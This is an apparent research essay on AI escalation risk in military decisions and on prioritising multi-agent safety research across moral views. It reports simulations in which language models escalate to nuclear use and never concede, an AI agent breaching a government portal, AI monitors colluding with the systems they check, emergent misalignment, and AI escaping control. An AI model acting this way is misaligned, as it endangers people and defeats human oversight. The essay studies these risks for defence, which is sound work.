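An AI adviser affects how officials interpret the other side's intent. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who feeds a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. An autonomous system can also respond itself, for instance by launching a cyberattack on the computers it identifies as the source of an intrusion.

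AI agents can also take ambiguous actions that no one ordered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the attack on Hugging Face and an Australian report that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a rival state's AI agent caused a similar breach during a period of tension, the target could easily mistake it for espionage.

When both sides automate their responses, the exchange may move too fast for the people in charge to control. Speed also gives armed forces a reason to accept this risk. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries.

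The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by two American market regulators that September, an investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices steadied.

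The crash shows that programs can produce a result their owners didn't want, even if each follows its instructions. A similar failure would be harder to fix in a war, where no authority can suspend the fighting for even five seconds and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. In the crash, one exchange had the authority to stop everyone at once, and buyers who thought the shares were cheap had a reason to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

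### Language models in war games

The best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five language models in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All the models escalated at first, none reduced tension over the course of a game, and all tended to start arms races. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give the kind of answers they prefer.

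Those models are long obsolete. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three much newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

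In 95% of the games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear gestures, such as putting their forces on alert. The table shows how often each model reached each of four escalation levels, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Nuclear gestures | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
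| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline to both rivals because it was so cautious, but it won 75% of games with one. The deadline also raised the median of its highest escalation level from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

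Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally, the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen extreme actions short of all-out war. Gemini started the only deliberate all-out war.

### What simulated choices show about real ones

A model playing a head of state is doing a different job from one listing options for a staff officer. Every game in Payne's tournament ended with a winner, and losing a war had no consequences for the model outside the game. Models are also trained on a great deal of strategic theory and fiction, and may play a leader the way those texts portray one. The samples are also small, since GPT-5.2's 14% means two appearances out of 14. A ministry can't use such figures to estimate how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

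Comparisons with people are more informative. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave national security experts and language models the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive, and changes in how the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected their responses. Models do not all share a single tendency to escalate. Jensen and colleagues, whose study Elbaum and Panter summarise, tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

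Elbaum and Panter, who defend military use, argue that these early experiments used models carelessly, without the instructions a competent user would add, and that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They also think governments will adopt the models anyway. Payne takes a middle position and regards simulation as a powerful tool for studying strategy, provided that researchers check it against what they know about human reasoning.

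The most useful result is how much GPT-5.2's behaviour changed between games with and without deadlines. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have approved it as a cautious adviser. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Whatever the cause, good behaviour in a calm test is weak evidence of good behaviour in a crisis, and that holds however realistic the game was.

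### Instructions and training that favour restraint

Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera's game from its peaceful starting point with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried two simple changes, running the game ten times with each. One was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions, which were about 1,800 words long.

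| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on how to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, the countries took no nuclear actions. Without any change, they had taken an average of 0.08 each per game, or about six in total over ten games. Tension still rose during the 14 days, but much less.

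These effects are large for so little effort. However, all eight countries received the same instruction, which would not happen with real opponents. The score also measures only escalation, so a country that surrendered on the first day would score well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's games show that a restrained player can lose when its opponents notice its restraint.

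Restraint on one side may still be enough to shrink a crisis. If A and B respond with different strengths, the crisis shrinks as long as the product of their two ratios is less than 1. If B's ratio is 0.8, A's can be anything below 1.25. But if A learns that B always answers mildly, A has a reason to push harder, and B may then lose territory without keeping the peace. Researchers could test this by giving the instruction to only one side and letting the other learn from experience.

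Lowering the temperature is a less reliable remedy than the table suggests. It makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is moderate. Jensen's seven models differed widely even at a temperature of 0.

Training might set firmer limits. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war, and Payne thinks it learned this limit. But it regularly escalated right up to it, and an opponent that knew this could have called its bluff. Developers who want a model to refuse the worst option should also check how readily it makes threats it won't carry out.

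### Human decision points

Another remedy is to require a person's approval before a system takes certain steps. The American and Chinese presidents discussed such a rule in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that President Xi had said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

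Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of what would count as human involvement. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or might only have to approve the operation. In the second case, software could choose targets for days after a general signed the order. The agreement between Trump and Xi is broader than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard because a weapon that waits for approval may look the same as one that doesn't.

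Even a rule that both sides obey may protect them less than it seems to. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the false alarm of 1983, could compare the computer's report of only five missiles with his own expectation that a real first strike would involve far more. An officer who gets all his information through one AI system has nothing to compare its advice with.

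Suppose an AI adviser wrongly reports an attack in one crisis out of 100. If a commander with time to check catches 90% of these errors, one crisis in 1,000 leads to a mistaken response. If the commander has only minutes and catches 30%, seven in 1,000 do. Having a commander check the reports could also make governments overconfident. If they therefore rely on the system in ten times as many crises, even the commander who catches 90% of the errors will make as many mistaken responses as there would have been in the original crises with no check.

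Payne's results also suggest that models may give more aggressive advice as a deadline approaches, when commanders have the least time to question it. Researchers could measure how time pressure affects officers' scrutiny by giving them faulty AI advice under different time limits and counting how often they accept it.

### Pauses when exchanges speed up

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far, and armed forces could adopt a similar rule. Two states might agree that if their systems respond to each other more than six times in an hour, both systems will stop until people have reviewed what happened. With responses every ten minutes and r at 1.2, officials would take over when the crisis was 3 times as intense as at the start, instead of 709 times.

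A pause rarely suits both sides equally. A state that is about to lose its radar stations cannot safely stop, while a state that has just completed an attack would welcome a pause. An attacker could provoke a pause to prevent the defender from responding, or keep its own actions just below the limit that triggers one. Each side would also have to trust that the other had stopped.

A pause with a fixed end could create new dangers. Half of Payne's games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline, and two ended exactly on it with nuclear strikes. If models or people behave this way in reality, the last minutes of a pause would be the most dangerous. Resuming only when officials on both sides agree would be safer.

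A state can get some of the benefit on its own. It could let its systems shoot down incoming missiles immediately but make them wait before any counterattack, which can usually be postponed. This lowers the number of exchanges without leaving the state defenceless. Researchers could work out which actions can wait and for how long.

### The American–Chinese incident channel

After their summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls them "SI incidents" because the administration prefers the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on the main points: the two countries will create the channel and hold a separate dialogue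 on the benefits and risks of AI, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Two months later, there was still little sign of a working channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Bessent described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. China's account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the summit produced no major breakthrough.

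Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each would have to make its own AI companies report them. The governments would then need a threshold for notification, and probably technical staff to handle it. He suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

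The channel would be most useful in the situation Payne simulated, when one side knows that its attack was an accident and the other doesn't, but the other side has to believe the message. Suppose one in five alarming cyberattacks from A is the work of a runaway AI agent. A always reports these, but it also falsely blames an agent for half of its deliberate attacks. When B hears that an attack was an accident, the chance that this is true is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. If A had to hand over records that B could check, and so could lie successfully about only 5% of its deliberate attacks, the chance would be 83%. A could refuse because such records might reveal how its systems work, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Methods for proving what an AI agent did without exposing everything else about it would address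 this problem, and developing them is a task for researchers rather than diplomats.

Politics could also close the channel when both sides need it most. Since 1998, the United States and China have had an agreement on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. Officials who exchange minor reports every month would at least know whom to call, although routine contact did not keep the maritime meetings going.

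### What needs a path from war to extinction

Much of this work is worthwhile on the near-term ground alone, since the harm from a disabled hospital or an accidental war counts in full on that ground. Governments have their own reasons to avoid wars they don't want, so they would do some of the testing without outside researchers. But they want to act faster than their rivals, which discourages them from adding delays. Liao says there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which suggests that even basic work remains to be done.

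Suppose there is a 1% chance of nuclear war in the next five years, and that AI errors or AI speed would cause a quarter of such wars. If research prevented 4% of these AI-caused wars, it would lower the chance of nuclear war by 0.01 percentage points. At 50 million deaths per war, that would save 5,000 lives in expectation. These figures are invented, but the estimate does not depend on any assumption about extinction. If the research programme cost $25 million, it would save a life for every $5,000 in expectation, which is in the range the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for the best malaria charities.

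Someone focused on extinction also has to estimate how likely a nuclear war is to cause it. If one nuclear war in 50 led to extinction, the same research would lower the chance of extinction by one in 500,000. A project that lowered it by one in 100,000 for the same money would be five times as good. This comparison depends heavily on the figure of one in 50, which can't be estimated from experiments with language models. For this person, general work on AI military advisers is hard to justify as a priority unless it concerns nuclear command or weapons that could kill almost everyone.

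Two of the remedies could also help prevent extinction without a war. Requiring a person to approve the use of force makes it harder for an AI system to take control of weapons, provided the system can't deceive that person. A government could also use an incident channel to warn others that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. The right threshold for such a warning depends on the aim. Chan's hospital trigger makes sense for limiting near-term damage, but someone worried about a permanent loss of control should prefer Triolo's, because an agent that escapes without hurting anyone may be the only warning before one that can't be stopped.

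Restraint, like waiting in a commitment race, may let the other side gain influence over humanity's future resources, which is a drawback on upside-focused grounds. Upside-focused reasons therefore most strongly support remedies that correct mistakes without requiring concessions, such as reliable proof that an attack was an accident.

A suffering-focused reader would keep less of this agenda than most readers would. The remedies mainly address wars between present-day states, and few of those lead to suffering on a cosmic scale. On the strictest suffering-focused views, the risk that war leads to extinction is no clear reason to do the work either. Such a reader might still want to know why no model in Payne's games made a concession, since a more powerful system with the same habit could carry out far worse threats. They would also add options that the games lack, such as accepting a loss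 to hurt an opponent for no strategic gain, to test whether models become spiteful under pressure.

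## How the ranking of the five directions changes with the value premises

Suffering-focused readers are less interested in escalation management than almost anyone else, and more interested in surrogate goals. The table shows the verdict on each research direction on each ground, followed by the assumption behind it. As before, k is the harm a unit of resources does when it is spent carrying out a threat, relative to the good it could have done.

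| Direction | Near-term | Extinction-focused | Upside-focused | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goals | Weak: AI agents rarely threaten one another yet | Mixed: they help if demands are limited, but can backfire if the demand is for permanent control | Weak at k = 1, strong at high k: threats at most double | Strong: threateners believe in the goals and switch to them |
| Threat-resistant bargaining | Moderate: some coercion continues despite ordinary safety training | Strong against demands for permanent control: refusal deters some of them | Strong: extortioners would waste what they took | Uncertain: refusal has to deter most threats |
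| Commitment races | Weak: firms can reverse their agents' instructions | Strong: states automate retaliation, and a clash could kill everyone | Moderate: both sides would have used the wasted resources well | Strong: clashes lead to executed threats, and research can prevent some |
| Collusion | Strong: pricing agents behave in real markets as they do in simulations | Strong: AI monitors may cover for the systems they check | Strong: colluders would use resources badly | Weak: the diverted resources would not have prevented suffering |
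| Escalation management | Strong: AI errors could start or worsen present-day wars | Moderate: a few such wars would end in extinction | Moderate: the remedies do not hand influence to worse actors | Weak: few present-day wars lead to suffering on a cosmic scale |

No direction is strong on every ground. Work on collusion comes closest, since it is rated weak only on the suffering-focused ground. The table shows only whether a direction does a worthwhile amount of good, so deciding which one to fund first requires numbers.

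### War and executed threats compared

All the inputs in this comparison are invented. Suppose that an extinction-scale war between AI systems has a probability of 2%, and that there is a 20% chance that executed threats take up 1% of all future resources. The war would destroy the whole value of the future, so its expected loss is 0.02. The threats would destroy 0.01(1 + k) of that value, so their expected loss is:

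0.2 × 0.01 × (1 + k) = 0.002(1 + k)

| k | Expected loss from war | Expected loss from threats | Which matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.004 | War, by a factor of 5 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.202 | Threats, by a factor of about 10 |

This ranks the problems, but it ranks the research only if the same budget would prevent the same share of each. If threat research prevents r times as large a share as war research does, the two are equally valuable when r × 0.002(1 + k) = 0.02, which gives:

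k = 10/r − 1

| Effectiveness of threat research relative to war research (r) | Threat research comes first if k is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 |

At r = 10, threat research comes first for anyone who sees any harm in executed threats beyond the wasted resources.

There are arguments for both a high and a low r. Clifton's 2021 overview of multi-agent work for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that very few people outside CLR did technical work on preventing the kinds of misalignment that lead to great suffering, which suggests that easy improvements may remain. He also argued that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than doing that and also getting everything else people want from AI. But he acknowledged that the best way to prevent such conflict may be to work on the more general problems of alignment and cooperation,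 and that if alignment has already failed, making a misaligned system less dangerous may be harder than preventing the failure would have been. War research also has the advantage that governments can try some remedies now, while nobody can yet observe how advanced AI systems respond to threats.

Beliefs about probabilities can matter as much as values, so two people who agree completely about how bad suffering is can still favour opposite research programmes. If the chance of an extinction-scale war were 0.2% instead of 2%, threats would matter more at any k above 0. If it were 20%, threats would matter more only if k exceeded 99.

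### A ranking of all five

The comparison so far leaves out collusion and successful extortion. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that AI systems collude to take permanent control, and that whenever executed threats take up 1% of resources, extortioners gain another 5% and waste it. Suppose, finally, that a fixed budget spent on a single direction would have one of these effects:

- Escalation management prevents 1% of the wars.
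- Collusion research prevents 1% of the takeovers.
- Research on commitment races prevents 0.6% of the wars and 0.6% of the executed threats, since incompatible commitments can lead to either.
- Surrogate goals make 1% of executed threats harmless, although the threateners still waste their resources.
- Threat-resistant bargaining reduces extortioners' gains by 1%. It leaves the number of executed threats unchanged, because there are fewer threats but targets refuse more of them.

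The table shows what each direction would then be worth, in millionths of the value of a future without these failures.

| Direction | k = 1 | k = 9 | k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation management | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Collusion | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Commitment races | 144 | 240 | 1,320 |
| Threat-resistant bargaining | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Surrogate goals | 20 | 180 | 1,980 |

Surrogate goals move from last place to first as k rises. Work on commitment races ranks first when k is between about 6 and 16, because it helps with both war and threats. Different inputs would move these boundaries, but only directions that reduce the harm from executed threats can gain from a higher k.

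Someone who cares only about survival would ignore k and value escalation management and collusion research at 200 each, commitment races at 120, and surrogate goals and bargaining rules at zero. The last two would have some value if some of the threats were threats to kill everyone, because they would then affect survival too.

### Views that count only one failure, or neither

A purely suffering-focused view does not count extinction as a loss. War still matters because its victims suffer, but their suffering is tiny compared with suffering on a cosmic scale, so the loss from war is set to zero. The crossover then disappears, because war research can't rank first however well it works. Surrogate goals rank first because they prevent 1% of the harm from executed threats, and work on commitment races comes second because it prevents 0.6%. Threat-resistant bargaining is worth nothing if, as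 assumed here, it leaves the number of executed threats unchanged, but it would regain value if refusal deterred more threats. The value of preventing a takeover depends on what the colluding systems would do with their power.

Someone with a near-term view may ignore both failures, so the ranking depends on harms that the calculation left out. In the earlier example, a $25 million programme on military AI saved 5,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, a round figure near what American agencies use, those lives are worth $50 billion. Customers in a $10 billion market would lose $100 million a year to a 1% overcharge, one five-hundredth as much.

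Escalation management would therefore come first by a wide margin. But this ranking depends on a guess about the chance of nuclear war, whereas collusion affects prices, which economists can measure. Someone who focuses on the near term because they distrust such guesses has a reason to put collusion first. Surrogate goals and commitment races come near the bottom in either case.

### What others list as priorities

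If values affect the ranking this much, people with different outlooks should publish different priorities. To some extent they do.

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden proposes work on surrogate goals, commitment races and AI systems that help people negotiate. He asks, for example, whether a language model with a surrogate goal would preserve it when designing future systems. His reasons do not depend on giving suffering priority. If misaligned AI systems escaped while humanity still had a chance of defeating them, a deal might be better for both sides than a war. An AI system that took over might also leave people a small utopia if it cared about them slightly, because the solar system is a negligible share of the resources within its reach. None of these projects addresses collusion between AI agents.

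Critch and Krueger's 2020 report starts from concern for humanity's survival. It sorts research by whether one or several people delegate to one or several AI systems, so it has a separate category for systems that serve different principals. The 2025 report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues covers more kinds of failure. As the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* summarises it, populations of interacting agents create risks of collusion, conflict, instability and new security weaknesses. Most of these risks matter even without any special view about suffering.

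The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has narrower priorities. It says that two agendas cover most of its current work. One is about safe Pareto improvements. The other, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, studies personas, bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. CLR's earlier experiments concentrated on suffering that results from conflict. The new persona agenda also covers AI systems that want to cause suffering for other reasons, so it focuses more on spite, sadism and punitiveness. This is what one would expect from people with a very high k, who care little whether a failed negotiation or a cruel motive causes the suffering.

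Funders without a declared focus on suffering have broader interests. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call for up to 10 million dollars with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* explains that market forces will solve some of the problems and that the money is for the rest. That standard favours research on collusion between pricing agents.

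The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating the abilities and tendencies that affect cooperation. One of the foundation's grants supports Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, who is developing ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce people. Her stated concern is misuse, but she also recognises that some of the same abilities, such as making credible commitments, help agents cooperate.

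The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security covers collusion, as well as agents that find agreements everyone prefers. Another of its calls, *Coordination and accountability*, is for ways to have AI agents monitor one another. Such schemes would depend on research into collusion.

### Why the lists are weak evidence about reasons

It is hard to infer people's reasons for supporting work on surrogate goals, though the inclusion of these goals in both CLR's and Finnveden's plans might suggest that people with different values have reached the same conclusion. The funding of the 2026 experiment illustrates the difficulty. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a Future of Life Institute fellowship on existential risk from AI supported Oesterheld's work, while CLR paid for Filip Sondej's. OpenAI contributed credits for its models, Anthropic gave free access to its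 own, and CLR covered the remaining computing costs. Vincent Conitzer, another member of the team, received 500,000 dollars from the Cooperative AI Foundation to set up a research lab at Carnegie Mellon University. This support doesn't show whether the experiment matters more for preventing extinction or suffering, and a company that gives researchers free access to its models may have no opinion on surrogate goals.

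The people behind the lists also influence one another. In the 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), DiGiovanni acknowledges significant input from Finnveden and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and credits Finnveden with noticing that one of the proposed algorithms could be exploited. Finnveden's list includes thanks to Christiano for discussions. Clifton helped write CLR's 2020 agenda, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report and the paper on the surrogate-goal experiment.

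Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a direction is worth funding, and that experts judge such questions correctly 70% of the time. Endorsements from three experts who judged independently would raise that chance to 93%. If two of them had adopted the first expert's opinion, it would rise only to 70%. The real figure is probably between the two.

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered an idea similar to surrogate goals. However, he did so in an article about avoiding outcomes worse than extinction, so his interest does not show that surrogate goals appeal to people who are unconcerned about such outcomes.

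The 2020 agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk favoured directions that people without its focus on s-risks would also value, so their wide appeal is not independent evidence that the choice was right. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because a direction may be missing from a list if the author considers it unimportant, thinks others are covering it or never thought of it. Finnveden, for example, wrote less about cooperative AI than about his other topics, partly because other people had already covered it.

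### Different questions within one direction

People can support the same direction, such as work on surrogate goals, but want different research from it. A developer with near-term aims wants to know whether a company's agent will treat a harmless threat as it would a real one, which the 2026 experiment tested. An upside-focused person with a low k needs to know how much more frequent threats would become. A suffering-focused person cares especially about whether a surrogate goal would survive in a misaligned system or be passed on to its successors. Finnveden's proposed experiment on how models design future systems would help answer this last question, but the 2026 experiment does not.

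Finnveden and CLR also have different reasons for wanting AI systems without spite, though both want to study how training shapes such traits. One of Finnveden's reasons is that spiteful systems make worse partners in a deal, including one that might save part of humanity's future. CLR fears that powerful malicious systems could produce outcomes worse than the destruction of all value.

People with different value premises could fund the same experiment on whether competitive training makes models spiteful, and still disagree about what to try next. CLR's persona agenda states a preference for misaligned AI systems that do not spread through space over ones that do. An extinction-focused person has no reason to care whether such a system spreads, and an upside-focused person might even want it to, if it would create something of value.

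Research with a suffering-focused motive can produce results that others need. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow task starts behaving badly on unrelated ones. Models that learned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave people. CLR's publication list gives rates of misaligned answers as high as 50%. Anyone who wants AI systems to remain under human control has a reason to understand emergent misalignment, whatever they think about suffering.

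Because of these differences, a direction is often too broad for a funder to choose as a whole. Suppose that studies of AI monitors do twice as much per dollar to prevent extinction as the best alternative, but make up only a fifth of research on collusion, and that the rest does nothing to prevent extinction. A donor focused on extinction would then achieve 40% as much as the alternative by funding all research on collusion, but twice as much by funding only the studies of monitors.

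### Whether the overlap is suspicious

Clifton's 2021 overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes making powerful systems more cooperative as "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". It would be convenient for a suffering-focused organisation if its priorities were also everyone else's, which is a reason to be wary of the claim. The usual name for this worry, suspicious convergence, comes from a 2016 essay by Gregory Lewis, who writes about effective altruism. His example is someone who believes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts, and then decides that it is also the best way to improve human welfare. That person probably wants to support the opera and has not looked hard for alternatives.

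A claim that one research direction is best on every moral view deserves more suspicion than a claim that some directions do reasonably well on all of them. Suppose four moral views rank 20 possible directions in completely unrelated ways. The chance that all four put the same direction first is one in 8,000. But each direction has a one in 16 chance of being in the upper half of all four rankings, so on average 1.25 of the 20 will be there by luck alone. Finding such directions is even less surprising if researchers went looking for them.

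The rankings are still somewhat related, because research that prevents wars is valuable for several reasons. Wars waste resources, kill people and can lead to threats being carried out. Someone trying to prevent suffering and someone trying to save lives can both want two nuclear powers to avoid automated retaliation.

A useful check is whether proponents would recommend something else if they had different values. Clifton partly passes, since he accepts that preventing conflict is more clearly important for people whose main aim is to avoid bad futures. CLR's move towards research on sadism and spite is also mildly reassuring, because it shows the organisation following its own values to a topic less connected to bargaining. The suspicion is harder to dismiss when someone recommends surrogate goals to a donor with k = 1, for whom collusion research would be worth ten times as much, given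 the inputs above.

### Dividing effort between moral views

Someone unsure how much weight suffering deserves might give 80% credence to the view that k = 1 and 20% to the view that k = 99. An obvious method is to average the losses, weighted by credence. The average k is 20.6, so the expected loss from threats is about 0.043, more than twice the loss from war. Threats would still rank first if the credence in the second view were just over 8%.

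This method relies on the hidden assumption that a unit of good is worth the same on both views, which disagree only about how bad the harm is. One could equally assume that the views agree about the harm and that the second values good things 1/99 as much as the first. With the same credences, the expected loss is then 0.016 from war and 0.0036 from threats, so war matters more than four times as much. Nothing in either view determines which assumption is right. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) includes normative uncertainty (uncertainty about what is right or valuable) among its subjects.

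Another method avoids comparing the sizes of values across views. The person divides the budget between the views in proportion to their credence in each, then makes any trade that is better on both. Suppose someone is evenly split between k = 1 and k = 99. Without trade, half the money goes to escalation management and half to surrogate goals. Using the earlier figures, this is worth 110 on the first view and 1,090 on the second. Spending the whole budget on commitment races instead would be worth 144 on the first view and 1,320 on the second. The change is therefore better on both views, although commitment races don't rank first on either.

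Research on commitment races works as a compromise because it prevents more than half as large a share of each failure as the specialised research does. If it prevented only 0.4% of wars and threats instead of 0.6%, it would be worth 96 on one view and 880 on the other, and splitting the money would be better on both. Someone unsure about k therefore has a particular reason to find out how effective this research is.

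These figures also assume that the last dollar spent in a field does as much good as the first, but progress usually gets harder as a field grows. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress, total spending should be split between war and threats in proportion to their expected losses. Even someone certain that k = 1 would then want a sixth of the total to go to threats, and someone certain that k = 99 would want an eleventh to go to war.

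The relevant quantity here is everyone's combined effort. Suppose 100 researchers already work on AI-related war and five work on threats. At k = 1, war matters five times as much as threats, but one more researcher would do four times as much good by working on threats. But if few people work on threats because the problems are too hard to solve in advance, another researcher would achieve little there under any value premises.
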